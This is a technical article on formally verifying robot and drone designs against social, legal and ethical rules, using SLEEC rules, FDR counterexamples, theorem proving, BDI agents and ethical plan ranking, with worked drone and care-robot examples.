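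These figures seem to be for untimed models, so they are a poor guide to how long a SLEEC check will take. On a large server, checking the drone took 14 seconds and checking the dressing robot took 863 seconds, and Getir Yaman and colleagues note that FDR is not optimised for timed models. State explosion could make it infeasible to check a robot with more sensors or longer deadlines.

An alternative to searching for a violation is to prove that the property holds. Isabelle is a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof and can find many of the steps itself. Suppose an engineer wants to know that the drone never starts its camera at 35 °C or below. A model checker tries each permitted temperature, but a proof can cover every real number at once because the only transition into `Recording` has the guard `temp > 35`.

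*Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP* (2018) brings this approach to RoboChart, using the gas-analysis part of the chemical detector as its example. Yan and colleagues use a more recent version, which describes a state machine as a set of variables, the conditions they must always satisfy and the operations that change them. To show that a machine can't get stuck, Isabelle calculates one condition for the whole machine, which its automatic tools can typically prove. Yan and colleagues' four case studies combine proof with model checking and include a mail-delivery robot and a robot that removes screws and adapts when it finds a new type.

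When automatic proof tools fail, an expert has to find the missing argument, and the failed attempt doesn't produce a trace showing the designers what went wrong. Getir Yaman and colleagues call theorem proving promising for SLEEC rules, but they ran their own checks with FDR.

Animation is less demanding. Ye and colleagues represent a robot's behaviour as an interaction tree, a possibly infinite tree in which each branch is a response to some input. Isabelle turns the tree into a program, and the user chooses each input, as the robot's surroundings would, and watches what the robot does. The program never builds the full set of states, so it can run models with infinitely many states, and it supports richer data than FDR does. The researchers found several faults in one of their models this way.

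However, an animation shows only the runs that somebody tries. When the design allows more than one transition, as in the foraging robot, the animator always picks the one listed first, so the user may never see the others. Ye and colleagues also had to write their models by hand, whereas RoboTool generates its CSP models automatically.

Simulation has the same limitation but can include physics. The RoboStar tools have a separate simulation language, RoboSim, in which engineers can describe the robot's body and movement as well as its software. For a drone near people, engineers can then examine what the state machine leaves out, such as how far the drone drifts in a moderate wind while its alarm is sounding.

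### Letting a language model do the writing

The remaining manual work is drawing the model, stating the properties and, sometimes, finding proofs. Yan and colleagues cite several attempts to translate requirements from English into temporal logic using language models, whose accuracy they describe as limited. They chose fixed templates instead. An engineer writes each requirement in a restricted form of English, and a program turns it into an assertion for FDR, PRISM or Isabelle. The same sentence always gives the same formula, which helps when an assessor asks where the formula came from. Language models have improved quickly, so Yan and colleagues' judgement of their accuracy may soon be out of date.

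A language model's mistakes are more dangerous in a RoboChart diagram than in a proof. Isabelle checks every step of a proof, so a wrong proof wastes time but can't establish anything false. RoboTool and FDR, however, will translate and check a wrong diagram as readily as a correct one. If a language model drew the drone's state machine and added a second look for people that the real software doesn't take, the design might pass a rule that the drone breaks. It therefore makes sense to let language models write proofs freely, but to have an engineer compare any diagram they draw with the actual software, transition by transition.

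## Running the check and reading its result

With the rule and the design both written as tock-CSP processes, a model checker can compare their traces. A design conforms to a rule if each of its traces, once everything irrelevant to the rule has gone, is a trace that the rule allows. The measures must also have the same values in both. For a design D and a rule R, Getir Yaman and colleagues define this in roughly these terms:

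```
For every trace t₁ of (D ; Stop), there is a trace t₂ of R such that
  (1) t₁ ↾ E = t₂ ↾ E
  (2) at each event in E, every measure in M has the same value
      in t₁ and t₂
```

E is the set of events that the rule mentions, M is the set of the rule's measures, and t ↾ E is the trace t with only the events in E kept. `Stop` is needed for designs that finish. For example, the drone's software ends if the battery becomes critical before filming starts, but a rule's process runs forever, so without `Stop` the checker could report the ending as a violation.

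E also has to include `tock`, although the published formula leaves it out. Without `tock`, a drone that flew home one second after its alarm and a drone that waited five minutes would both appear as "alarm, go home", and the check could not detect a broken time limit. Getir Yaman and colleagues state that the check enforces deadlines, so they evidently intend E to include it.

The check tests only whether the rule allows everything the design does. The design may do less than the rule allows, so a drone that never sounds its alarm conforms to every rule that the alarm would trigger.

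### Why measures need special treatment

FDR normally compares processes by refinement, which in its simplest form means that every trace of the design is also a trace of the specification. The drone would fail this test against Rule2, the two-second alarm rule, at its first event, because it begins by reading the wind speed and Rule2's process contains no such event. Removing irrelevant events solves that problem, but the drone would still fail because of how it reads measures. Rule2's process reads `personNearby` once, when the camera starts, while the drone reads it every second, so the drone's second reading would count as a violation under ordinary refinement.

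Calinescu and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the standard notion of conformance, which doesn't separate what a robot does from how it perceives its surroundings. For example, a robot can follow a rule that applies above a certain temperature without reading a thermometer, if it gets the same information another way. The adapted check therefore compares the values of the measures and lets the design read them in any order.

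The definition doesn't cover the case where a rule uses a measure that the design never reads, so there is no value to compare. If the tool could fill in whichever value let the design pass, a drone that never looked for people would satisfy Rule2. A team can find out how the tool handles this by running the check on the design of such a drone, which should fail.

### The steps in SLEEC-TK

The instructions published with the tool, *SLEEC-TK*, describe a short routine:

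1. Put the rules and the RoboChart model in one project in Eclipse, the programming environment that hosts the tool, and set the path to FDR.
2. Check the file `instantiations.csp`, which sets the range of each numeric measure.
3. List the checks in an assertions file.
4. Right-click that file and choose RoboTool, then Run. FDR works in the background.
5. Read the table of passes and failures that opens at the end.
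6. To study a failure, load the generated CSP file into FDR and open the counterexample there.

The assertions file can contain both checks on the model itself and checks against the rules. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic* gives an example for the ALMI home-care robot. Two assertions test whether the model can get stuck and whether it is deterministic, meaning that the same events always leave it with the same options. Three more compare the model with Rule1, Rule2 and Rule4.

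UoY-RoboStar's *SLEEC-tutorial*, the practice material for the tutorial by Ribeiro and colleagues, packages the tools to run in a web browser. It gives expected results for the dressing robot (the first two assertions pass and the third fails), so newcomers can confirm that their installation works. FDR's probe, which the tutorial demonstrates, displays a process as a tree of possible events. An engineer can follow a counterexample through the rule's tree to find the exact event at which the design stops matching the rule.

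Lawyers and ethicists will still need an engineer to explain the trace to them. SLEEC-LLM, the language-model tool that explains conflicts between rules, doesn't yet explain failed designs, though *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* lists this as future work.

### The drone goes home too soon

When Getir Yaman and colleagues checked the drone against its original Rule3, which bans flying home for five minutes after an alarm, FDR returned this trace:

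```
windSpeed.light, temperature.36, CameraStart, personNearby.true,
batteryCharged.false, SoundAlarm, tock, BatteryCritical, GoHome
```

| Event | What happens in the design | What Rule3 allows next |
|---|---|---|
| `windSpeed.light`, `temperature.36` | The drone reads its sensors | Alarm or flight home |
| `CameraStart` | It starts recording | Alarm or flight home |
| `personNearby.true`, `batteryCharged.false` | It finds a person and a low battery | Alarm or flight home |
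| `SoundAlarm` | It warns the person | 300 tocks and nothing else |
| `tock` | One second passes | 299 more tocks |
| `BatteryCritical` | The battery signal arrives | 299 more tocks, since Rule3 doesn't mention this event |
| `GoHome` | It flies home | Rule3 forbids this |

Reduced to what matters for Rule3, the trace is `SoundAlarm, tock, GoHome`.

Some values in a counterexample don't matter. A moderate wind would have led to the same result, since the drone can film in any wind that isn't strong. The temperature matters because the drone starts its camera only above 35 °C, and the battery reading matters because the drone goes home only if the battery isn't charged.

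Allowing the drone to film only if its battery is charged at the start would not fix the problem, because the battery can run down while the camera is on and cause the same violation a few minutes later. Keeping the drone in the air until the five minutes are up would satisfy the rule, but the drone might well crash.

### The home-care robot finishes its errand

Calinescu and colleagues describe a candidate design for the ALMI robot whose engineers have accidentally let it finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The rule about falls, R3, requires a call within four minutes, unless the user doesn't assent. The counterexample, in which one tock is a minute, runs like this:

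| Tocks since the fall | Events | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | `MealTime`, `userOccupied.false`, `InformUser`, then one tock and `FetchingIngredients` | The robot tells the user that it is time to eat and goes to fetch the ingredients |
| 0 | `HumanOnFloor` | The user falls |
| 3 | `AbandonFetchingIngredients` | The robot gives up its errand |
| 5 | `humanAssents.true`, `CallEmergencySupport` | It establishes that the user assents and calls for help |

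Only the five tocks after the fall count towards the deadline, not the one before it. The fifth is the first event that R3 forbids, so the robot has broken the rule before it calls anyone, although the trace continues for two more events. The first forbidden event in a counterexample isn't always the last one listed, so it helps to look for it when reading the trace.

The trace also shows how long each step took. If the steps after the errand never take more than two minutes, the robot must drop the errand within two minutes of the fall. But the engineers can't assume that two-minute limit from one trace, because another run of the same design might take longer over those steps. They have to change the design and run the check again.

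The robot reads `humanAssents` five minutes after the fall, but R3's process reads it at the instant of the fall. If the value was false at that instant, R3 banned the call for only four minutes, so a call after five minutes complied with the rule. Calinescu and colleagues count the run as a violation, so they must be assuming that the "yes" the robot read later was already true when the user fell.

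### The dressing robot calls for help too early

The dressing robot failed its Rule4, which covers a user who gives up on getting dressed:

```
when DressingAbandoned then {RetryAgreed within 2 minutes
  otherwise {SupportCalled unless not assentToSupportCalls}}
```

FDR's counterexample was:

```
UserFallen, DressingStarted, assentToSupportCalls.true, CallSupport,
roomTemperature.-2, DressingAbandoned
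```

The events look jumbled because two state machines are running side by side. One detects the fall, confirms that the user has agreed to support calls, and starts a call. The other starts to dress the user, reads the room temperature, and registers that the user has abandoned the attempt. The trace contains no `tock`, so all this takes no time in the model.

The design requires the call to go through within 60 seconds. But Rule4 has just started its two-minute wait for the user to agree to another try, and during that wait its process allows `RetryAgreed` but not `SupportCalled`. The printed trace stops just before the violation, so the reader has to add the missing `SupportCalled` event.

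Here, Rule4 forbids the robot from calling promptly for help when someone has fallen. The experts who wrote the rule probably didn't intend that. They wanted the robot to let the user try again before it reported a failed dressing, and the ban on every other support call is a side effect of how the equations treat "otherwise".

### Would a longer deadline fix it?

Getir Yaman and colleagues blame the 60-second deadline, which they describe as an extra requirement the design engineer had followed. A domain expert agreed that one minute was too strict, and the proposed fix was to relax the deadline. Working through the rules suggests that a longer deadline wouldn't help.

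A longer deadline wouldn't prevent early calls. If the robot had 180 seconds to complete the call, it could still complete it in ten and break Rule4. Relaxing a deadline only adds traces to a design, and conformance requires every trace to be acceptable, so a longer deadline can't turn a failure into a pass. To satisfy Rule4, engineers would have to make the robot wait to call until the two minutes were over or the user had agreed to try again.

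Both changes would break Rule3, the dressing robot's rule about falls. It requires `SupportCalled` within one minute of a fall if the user has agreed to calls and there is no emergency. So the engineer's "extra" deadline matches a limit already in the rules, and it is why the design passed Rule3. With a 61-second deadline, the model would include a run in which the 61st tock passes before the call, which Rule3 doesn't allow.

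The two rules clash. Suppose the user falls at second 0 and abandons dressing at second *a* (negative if before the fall), and the robot hasn't yet called.

- Rule3 requires the call by second 60.
- Rule4 forbids the call until second *a* + 120, unless the user agrees to try again first.

Without that agreement, the robot can obey both rules only if *a* + 120 ≤ 60, which means that the user gave up at least a minute before falling. If the user gives up later than that but before the call, the robot has no permitted time to make the call. This could easily happen, because someone who falls while putting on a coat will probably stop putting it on.

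The check for conflicts between rules nevertheless passed this pair, because it requires only that some event other than `tock` can still follow, whatever has happened so far. Suppose the user falls and abandons dressing at the same moment, and 60 seconds go by. Rule3 now allows no more time to pass before the call, and Rule4 blocks the call. But Rule4 still allows `RetryAgreed`, and Rule3 can't block that event because it doesn't mention it, so the check reports no conflict. If the user agrees, Rule4's wait ends and the call can go ahead.

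The way out depends on a person who is lying on the floor agreeing, at that exact second, to try getting dressed again. The robot can ask the person to agree but can't make them. `RetryAgreed` and `SupportCalled` are both declared simply as events in the SLEEC language, so the test treats a person's agreement as something that can always occur, like an action the robot can take.

A stricter test would block any response that depends on a person and then look for a deadlock. In CSP this takes one more parallel process (leaving out the one that stores the measures):

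```
(Rule3 |[SupportCalled]| Rule4) |[RetryAgreed]| Stop
```

`Stop` never allows `RetryAgreed`, so nothing can happen after 60 tocks and FDR would report the conflict. Authors would have to mark which events belong to people. They should block only those that serve as responses, because blocking triggers such as `UserFallen` would keep the rules from ever applying.

The simplest fix is probably to give the two calls different names, such as `FallSupportCalled` and `DressingSupportCalled`, in both the rules and the design. Rule4 would then delay only the call about dressing. The support team might occasionally get two calls about the same person, but that seems a minor drawback.

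### What failed, and what to change

These are the results for the two robots once the experts had repaired their rule sets:

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the repaired set | 9 | 16 |
| Rules checked against the design | 2 | 5 |
| Passed | 1 | 4 |
| Failed | 1 | 1 |
| Total checking time | 14 seconds | 863 seconds (four rules) |

The drone failed Rule13, which requires it to go home when the battery becomes critical, unless somebody is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum. In that case, it must sound its alarm instead. The drone does not check for a person at that point and flies home. The trace that broke the original Rule3 would also break Rule13 if the maximum were 35 °C or lower and the person were still there. For this failure, Getir Yaman and colleagues conclude that the design has to change. Sounding the alarm and then flying home would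 be enough, because Rule13 requires nothing further once the alarm has sounded.

That new design would break the original Rule3, which banned the flight home after any alarm. It is compatible with `Rule3-modified`, which applies only if the battery is charged when the alarm sounds. This narrower rule is the only one in the table that the drone passed. The experts had narrowed it while resolving conflicts and redundancies among the rules, before this round of design checks, so it is less likely that they changed it to help the drone pass.

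That suspicion is reasonable whenever a rule changes and the design doesn't, because an engineer with a failed check and a deadline will find it easier to edit one line of text than to redraw a state machine. Getir Yaman and colleagues take such failures back to the rule's authors and the other stakeholders. For the dressing robot, relaxing the 60-second limit changes how long a person may lie on the floor, so it is more than an engineering detail. After any change, the team should recheck every rule, including those that passed before.

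Two of the published passes seem inconsistent with the published descriptions of the designs. One is for `Rule3-modified`. The drone checks its battery every second, so the battery could read as charged when the alarm sounds and as low four minutes later. A critical signal would then send the drone home during the five-minute ban. The other pass is for the dressing robot's curtain rule, which requires the robot to open the curtains for a highly distressed user, but according to the description, the robot refuses anyone who is underdressed or highly distressed.

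The descriptions may be loose, since the checker works from the diagrams, or the tool may match readings to events differently from the equations. FDR can settle such questions with an assertion that tests whether a process has a particular trace. UoY-RoboStar uses this to confirm a counterexample about redundant rules, showing that one rule allows the trace and the other doesn't. An engineer could write out the drone's suspicious run and test whether the design can perform it.

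### When a pass proves little

Getir Yaman and colleagues did not check most of the rules in the two repaired sets. They set aside seven of the drone's nine rules and 11 of the dressing robot's 16 because the designs lacked events that those rules mention. The results table lists only the rules named in the assertions file, so unchecked rules don't appear in it. Comparing the number of rules in the table with the number in the full set shows whether any were left out.

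Setting a rule aside is harmless if its trigger can't occur, but less so if only the response is missing from the design. For example, one of the dressing robot's rules, for users with particular clothing preferences, is triggered by `DressingStarted` and requires the robot to dress the user in a certain kind of clothing. The design includes the trigger but not the response, so the robot will start dressing these users and be unable to do what the rule requires. Getir Yaman and colleagues class the rule as not relevant, but "failed" would be more accurate.

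A rule can also pass because its trigger never occurs in the model, even though the model includes the event. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) describes ready-made RoboChart assertions, including one that tests whether the model can reach a given state. If the drone can't reach `Recording`, a pass on Rule2 is meaningless. Each exception needs the same reachability test, since a rule with three outcomes may have been checked on only one.

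The dressing robot's counterexample may show this. It gives the room temperature as −2 °C, which is unusual for a home and suggests that the model used a small default range around zero. The robot's rule about dressing times changes its deadline at 19 °C and again at 17 °C, so if the range stopped short of 17 °C, the checker tested only the coldest case. The paper doesn't give the range, but anyone with the model can find it in the instantiations file.

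A design can also pass emptily if time can stop in its model. Suppose the drone's design puts a two-second deadline on the alarm, but the modelled loudspeaker is never ready. After two tocks, the model can neither sound the alarm nor let a third tock pass. Only that third tock would break Rule2, so the design passes, even though a real drone would keep filming without sounding the alarm. An assertion that the model can't deadlock catches this if everything has stopped, but not if another component keeps exchanging events forever while no time passes. To find that case, engineers can hide every event except `tock` and use FDR to check for divergence, which is endless hidden activity.

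Neither test would expose the dressing robot's assumption about its phone connection, because the model lets the call go through at any moment.

Mismatched names have different effects depending on which name is wrong:

| Name that differs between rule and design | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The trigger | Pass, because the rule never applies |
| An event that the rule forbids | Pass, because the design never performs it under that name |
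| An event that the rule requires by a deadline | Failure, even if the robot does the right thing |

A false failure gets noticed because somebody will read the counterexample and see that the robot did what the rule requires under another name. False passes are more dangerous because they can go unnoticed. If the drone's design had `goHome` where Rule3 has `GoHome`, the drone could leave at any time and still pass the check. A team that screens its rules by comparing names might also set Rule3 aside as irrelevant, so it wouldn't appear in the results.

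Engineers can catch most of these problems by breaking the design on purpose. For example, if they delete the alarm from the drone's `Recording` state, Rule2 should fail. If it still passes, either the camera never starts, no reading ever shows a person nearby, the clock has stopped, or a name doesn't match. For a model as small as the drone's, this takes a few seconds of computing time per rule.

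## Other formal methods for drones and ethical choices

A SLEEC check shows whether a design obeys a set of rules. Some developers need to show something else, for instance that an aircraft makes the decisions aviation law expects of a pilot, or that a robot chooses sensibly when every option breaks a rule. Researchers have built other methods for this, and which one to use depends mostly on what the developer has to show.

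### An aircraft and the Rules of the Air

Britain's Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, plus pictures. When Webster and colleagues checked a pilotless aircraft against three of them, they reasoned that regulators already know how to certify an airframe and an autopilot. The missing evidence concerned the software that replaces the pilot. They wrote the three rules in temporal logic, where G means "always":

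| Rule | Formula (lightly simplified) |
|---|---|
| Turn right if another aircraft approaches head-on | G (objectApproaching → direction = right) |
| Near an aerodrome, make all turns to the left unless told otherwise | G (changeHeading ∧ nearAerodrome ∧ ¬toldOtherwise ∧ ¬objectApproaching → direction ≠ right) |
| Do not taxi without permission | G (taxiing → haveClearance) |

The second formula adds a condition that is not in the quoted regulation, `¬objectApproaching`. Without it, an aircraft that met another head-on near an aerodrome would have to turn right under one rule and left under the other. The researchers chose this pair partly because the two can conflict, and their formula gives priority to avoiding a collision. This is an interpretation of the law, though one that most pilots would surely accept. The single variable `toldOtherwise` also stands for several things, including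 ground signals, the traffic pattern and a controller's instructions.

They did not attempt the whole text because it had too many rules for one study and many are imprecise. Some depend on likelihood, expectation or the other pilot's intention. They also left out rules about specific heights and distances, because their model contained neither. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, judged that formalising all the rules would be impractical.

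The first version of the aircraft's software was a simple model for SPIN, a widely used model checker. Simulated sensors sent alerts at arbitrary moments, so SPIN checked every order in which the alerts could arrive. The model satisfied all three rules, and each check took milliseconds.

### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

The second version was a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. Its beliefs are the information it currently holds, which may be wrong. Its desires are its long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is acting on now. A programmer supplies plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. For example, if the agent is in normal flight, a new belief that an aircraft is approaching might trigger a plan to turn right. These terms are metaphors, but they make the reasons for each decision explicit, so an investigator can look them up.

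The agent had 44 plans, and the researchers checked it with Agent JPF, a model checker that executes the agent program itself and explores every branch. Engineers therefore don't need a separate model of the decision software, which removes one possible source of error. However, checking each rule took minutes or hours instead of milliseconds.

Rules for a BDI agent refer to its beliefs, so the head-on rule becomes "whenever the agent believes that an object is approaching, it believes that its direction is right". An aircraft that never notices the approaching object would satisfy this rule, so the proof covers only the agent's decision, and the sensors need separate tests.

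To test whether the check could catch an ordinary programming mistake, Webster and colleagues removed collision avoidance's priority over navigation. The checker found the resulting fault, which was that the aircraft began turning right to avoid the other aircraft, then immediately turned left to get back on course.

They also made the agent consider what the other aircraft intends to do. If an approaching aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and turning right would make a collision more likely. The agent therefore turns left, which breaks the rule as written. The researchers replaced the rule with three, for when the other aircraft intends to go left, intends to go right, or has unknown intentions, and the agent satisfied all three. They defend this as airmanship, the good sense that the authorities expect of a human pilot. That seems right, but the programmers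 rewrote the law to fit the agent's behaviour, and a regulator ought to approve such a change.

### Adding distances and fuel

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, the 2014 follow-up by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, contains 23 properties. Eight came from the Rules of the Air, and 15 concerned airmanship, such as checking the fuel before taxiing.

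Several of the translations simplify the rules heavily. Three duties to avoid other aircraft become one formula: if the agent believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it will eventually switch to emergency avoidance. This captures the duties only if the sensors detect every intruder, the route planner finds a safe way round and the flight controls follow it, all of which the researchers state as assumptions. The formula also sets no deadline, so an agent would comply even if it switched after the two aircraft had passed each other.

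Checking the rule against flying within 500 feet of anything requires a model that includes distances. The researchers modelled a head-on encounter and compared it with a detailed flight simulator. The aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in the simulator. The researchers attributed the difference mainly to the modelled aircraft turning instantly. After they added a realistic turning rate of 0.83 degrees per second, the separation in the model fell to 929 feet. The agent kept to the rule for every sensor range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet, in steps of one metre. The model still overstated the separation by 109 feet, so a result only just above 500 feet would have been weak evidence that the agent kept to the rule.

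A more detailed model can also cover fewer cases. If the sensor's only output is "intruder" or "no intruder", a checker can try both at every step. If no intruder comes close enough in a physical model, the avoidance plans never run and so are not tested. Webster and colleagues recommend using several models at different levels of detail.

The most persuasive result was the accidental discovery of a bug. The agent received a fuel reading at three points in its flight but deleted old readings at only two of them, so it could store two different fuel levels at once and approve a route it had too little fuel to fly. The checker found the bug in under six minutes. Confirming the repair took almost two hours because the checker had to complete its search to show that the design passed. Simulated flights had missed the bug because the aircraft always had plenty of fuel.

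Simulation is still useful. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) cites a study of 33 bugs from a robot's field test. Even a crude simulation reproduced all but one of them.

### Approving a flight from a questionnaire

Some aviation rules apply to the operator instead of the software. Varanasi, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming*, encoded the general part of a safety code for American model-aircraft flyers. Answer set programming is a way of writing rules so that a solver can work out which conclusions follow from a set of facts. The code permits a model heavier than 55 pounds only if a special programme has certified it, which becomes:

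`violation_7 :- aircraft_weighs_above_55_pounds, not certified_by_ama_large_program.`

The symbol `:-` means "if", and `not` means that the solver can't prove what follows. This makes exceptions easy to write, but a missing fact has the same effect as a "no". The operator answers a series of yes-or-no questions, and the solver lists any violations with the reasons in plain English. It also finds the smallest change that would remove the violations, such as getting the aircraft certified. The ten general rules took 15 lines of code, which ran in an average of 86 milliseconds on a laptop.

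The program is short enough to compare with the English by hand, and several of its printed rules don't match:

- One rule tells flyers to use an established safety line to keep aircraft away from spectators. The program reports a violation if they do use one, apparently because of a missing `not`.
- Another rule bans flying within 25 feet of other people except during take-off and landing, or where competition regulations allow it. The program excuses only a pilot who meets both exceptions.
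- The rule against reckless flying treats anyone with a previous violation as reckless.

These may be mistakes in the printed listing, but an operator who followed the program's advice on the safety line would make the flight more dangerous. A reviewer could catch them by testing each rule on one obviously safe and one obviously unsafe flight.

### Every layout of obstacles at once

A drone's route may be safe on the map its developers tested and unsafe on another. Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, a 2026 paper, check a fixed mission policy against every arrangement of obstacles and no-fly zones within stated limits. They use an SMT solver (for satisfiability modulo theories), a satisfiability checker that can handle arithmetic. The question they put to it has this shape:

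∃ layout, run: (the layout is within the limits) ∧ (the run follows the drone's policy in that layout) ∧ (the run breaks a mission requirement)

If the solver finds a solution, the developers get a layout and the flight that goes wrong in it. If none exists, the policy is safe in every permitted layout.

This is useful because the number of possible layouts is so large. In a space divided into 10 × 10 × 10 cells, there are about 166 million ways to place three one-cell obstacles. A test team might simulate flights through a few thousand of these layouts, while the solver analyzes them all together without listing each one.

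The model includes movement in three dimensions, altitude limits and a battery that runs down, and it represents failure as an emergency state from which the drone can't safely recover. The guarantee covers only the conditions that were modelled, so a policy that is safe with up to three obstacles may fail with four. The drone in the model also moves in discrete steps, so engineers have to make sure that it can't jump across a thin obstacle between steps.

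This is the natural choice for rules about where a drone may go, but it is less suited to rules about consent or distress, which depend more on what has happened between the robot and a person than on location.

### Choosing the least bad plan

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule, so a violation does not necessarily mean that something is wrong with the design. The best a machine can do then is break the least important rule. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues developed a BDI agent for this situation in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016). *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier account by the same group, explains how the agent works.

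The agent, called Ethan, normally follows plans that engineers have verified in advance. If it has no plan for its situation or its plan has failed, it requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each new plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and Ethan ranks the plans.

Each concern has a rank, and a higher number is worse. To compare two plans, Ethan in effect looks at the worst concern each one violates and prefers the plan whose worst violation is milder. If those violations have the same rank, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If the counts also match, it moves down to the next rank.

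In the main example, an unmanned aircraft is lining up on a runway when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and a member of the airport staff has strayed onto the ground to the right. The planner offers three routes:

| Route | Concerns at risk, with their ranks | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to itself (1), hitting airport hardware (2) | 2 |
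| Turn right | Damage to itself (1), hitting a person (3) | 3 |
| Go straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

Ethan turns left. Going straight on violates only one concern, but it is the most serious one, so that route comes last. Adding up the ranks would have made turning right and going straight on equally bad, at four points each.

Another example treats the Rules of the Air as concerns. Breaking the rule about turning right has rank 2, hitting an object has rank 3, and hitting an aircraft has rank 4. The aircraft may therefore break the law to avoid a collision, but not for convenience.

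The researchers used model checking to prove that Ethan follows its ranking. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) summarises the property: the agent selects a plan that violates a principle only when all the other available plans are worse. The 2016 paper adds the qualification "to the best of its beliefs".

The proof depends heavily on the planner's labels. Ethan checks only whether a plan puts a concern at risk, not how likely or severe the harm would be. If the planner gave both the same label, a one-in-a-million chance of hitting someone would rule out a plan just as a near-certain collision would. Somebody has to decide how small a risk can be left unlabelled, and that decision matters at least as much as the ranking. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planner's output by hand for each scenario.

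The ranking itself can also be wrong. The program listing for the brake-failure example reverses the order used in the text, with 1 for hitting a manned aircraft and 4 for damage to the drone itself. The listing for the Rules of the Air example follows the text. If Ethan applied the published definition to the first listing, it would drive at the manned aircraft, and the property would still hold because that plan would be the least bad under the ranking it was given.

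Drechsler and Plump (2026) use a similar ranking in *Formal Raising* and point out that it handles exceptions without "unless" clauses. For example, if protecting life outranks truthfulness, a machine will lie to an attacker who asks where somebody is, although no rule mentions attackers. When two actions violate equally many concerns at every rank, their program reports that its rules can't decide, so a person can step in.

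The drawback is that the same ranking applies in every situation. A SLEEC rule, by contrast, can put privacy first when someone wants the curtains shut and safety first when they have fallen. Drechsler and Plump also allow strict rules that override every ranked concern, but these can easily go wrong. In their example, non-discrimination is a strict rule but protecting life is not, so the program would endanger a life to avoid even trivial discrimination.

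People also disagree about the ranking. Dennis and Fisher argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics* (2024) that asking stakeholders for their values isn't enough to guarantee that an ethical machine is correct, because some dilemmas have no agreed answer. A proof that the machine follows a given ranking is still useful, because critics can then debate the ranking without wondering whether the machine follows it.

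### Predicting what each action would do

Ethan relies on labels supplied with each plan. A robot can instead work out the consequences by simulating every action before it chooses one. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) verified a "consequence engine" that works this way in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*.

In their scenario, people are walking towards a hole. A robot should normally avoid colliding with them, but a collision is better than a fall. For each action, the engine predicts what will happen to each human and robot and scores each outcome, such as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. It keeps the actions with the lowest total score for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for robots. The robot picks the remaining action that takes it closest to its goal.

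Adding up scores can lead to different choices than ranking. Colliding with two people carries a penalty of 8 points, so the engine selects it over letting one person fall. Colliding with three carries a penalty of 12, so the engine would let the one person fall. Under Ethan's ranking, the robot would never let the person fall to avoid collisions, however many people it had to bump.

The researchers modelled one robot and two humans on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the middle. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. Using a model checker, the researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal, but they could not prove that the humans were always safe, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the person in danger. They did prove the narrower property that if the robot believes a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them,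 that human never falls. They also proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will let a human fall only if it predicts a fall for every other action too.

The researchers point out that the first of these results is partly due to luck. If both humans were in danger and within reach, the robot could save only one. That never happened on this grid, because the hole blocked the way to the second human whenever both were in danger. Exporting the model to PRISM, the probabilistic checker, showed that the first human never falls and the second sometimes does.

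Earlier experiments, in which small real robots stood in for the humans, give a better idea of how well such an engine protects people. With one "human", the robot succeeded every time. With two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in only 9%. A machine can often fail to prevent harm even when it makes the best choice available, so a proof about its choices does not replace measuring outcomes.

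In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues combine the simulation with a BDI reasoner in a separate ethical layer that moderates the actions of an otherwise ordinary robot controller. The layer logs its reasoning so investigators can later find out why the robot acted as it did. It compares actions by how close each would leave the human to danger, the robot to danger and the robot to its goal. The researchers also give informal proofs that these comparisons are consistent, because the robot would have no best action if A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

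### Obligation and permission

Temporal logic describes what happens, while laws and ethical rules describe what ought to happen. Shea-Blymyer (2020), in *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety*, argues that temporal logic alone is therefore the wrong tool for reasoning about a machine's obligations. Deontic logic adds an operator O for "it is obligatory that". In the standard version, an action is forbidden if there is an obligation not to do it, and permitted if there is no such obligation:

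- F *p* = O ¬*p*
- P *p* = ¬O ¬*p*

The difference shows most clearly after something has gone wrong. Suppose the firefighting drone must warn a bystander that it is filming, and must delete the footage if it fails to. The second duty begins only when the drone breaks the first, and logicians call it a contrary-to-duty obligation:

O *warn* ∧ (¬*warn* → O *delete*)

A drone may have a duty to warn the people it films and a second duty to delete the footage if it fails to warn them. A temporal formula for "the drone always warns" becomes false at the first failure. A SLEEC rule can add deletion as a fallback with "otherwise", but a drone that takes the fallback has complied with the rule. In deontic logic, deleting the footage fulfils the second duty, but the drone has still breached the first. An assessor needs that distinction to count how often the drone filmed people without warning them.

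Shea-Blymyer uses a version of deontic logic that derives an agent's obligations from the choices it has. Roughly, one action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever else happens, and better in some cases. The agent ought to bring about whatever all its undominated actions guarantee. Shea-Blymyer applied this logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's rules for driverless cars, which include principles such as "right-of-way is given, not taken", and derived undesirable consequences from them. This is perhaps the best use of the method, because it can reveal that a rule has unintended consequences before anyone builds a car to follow it.

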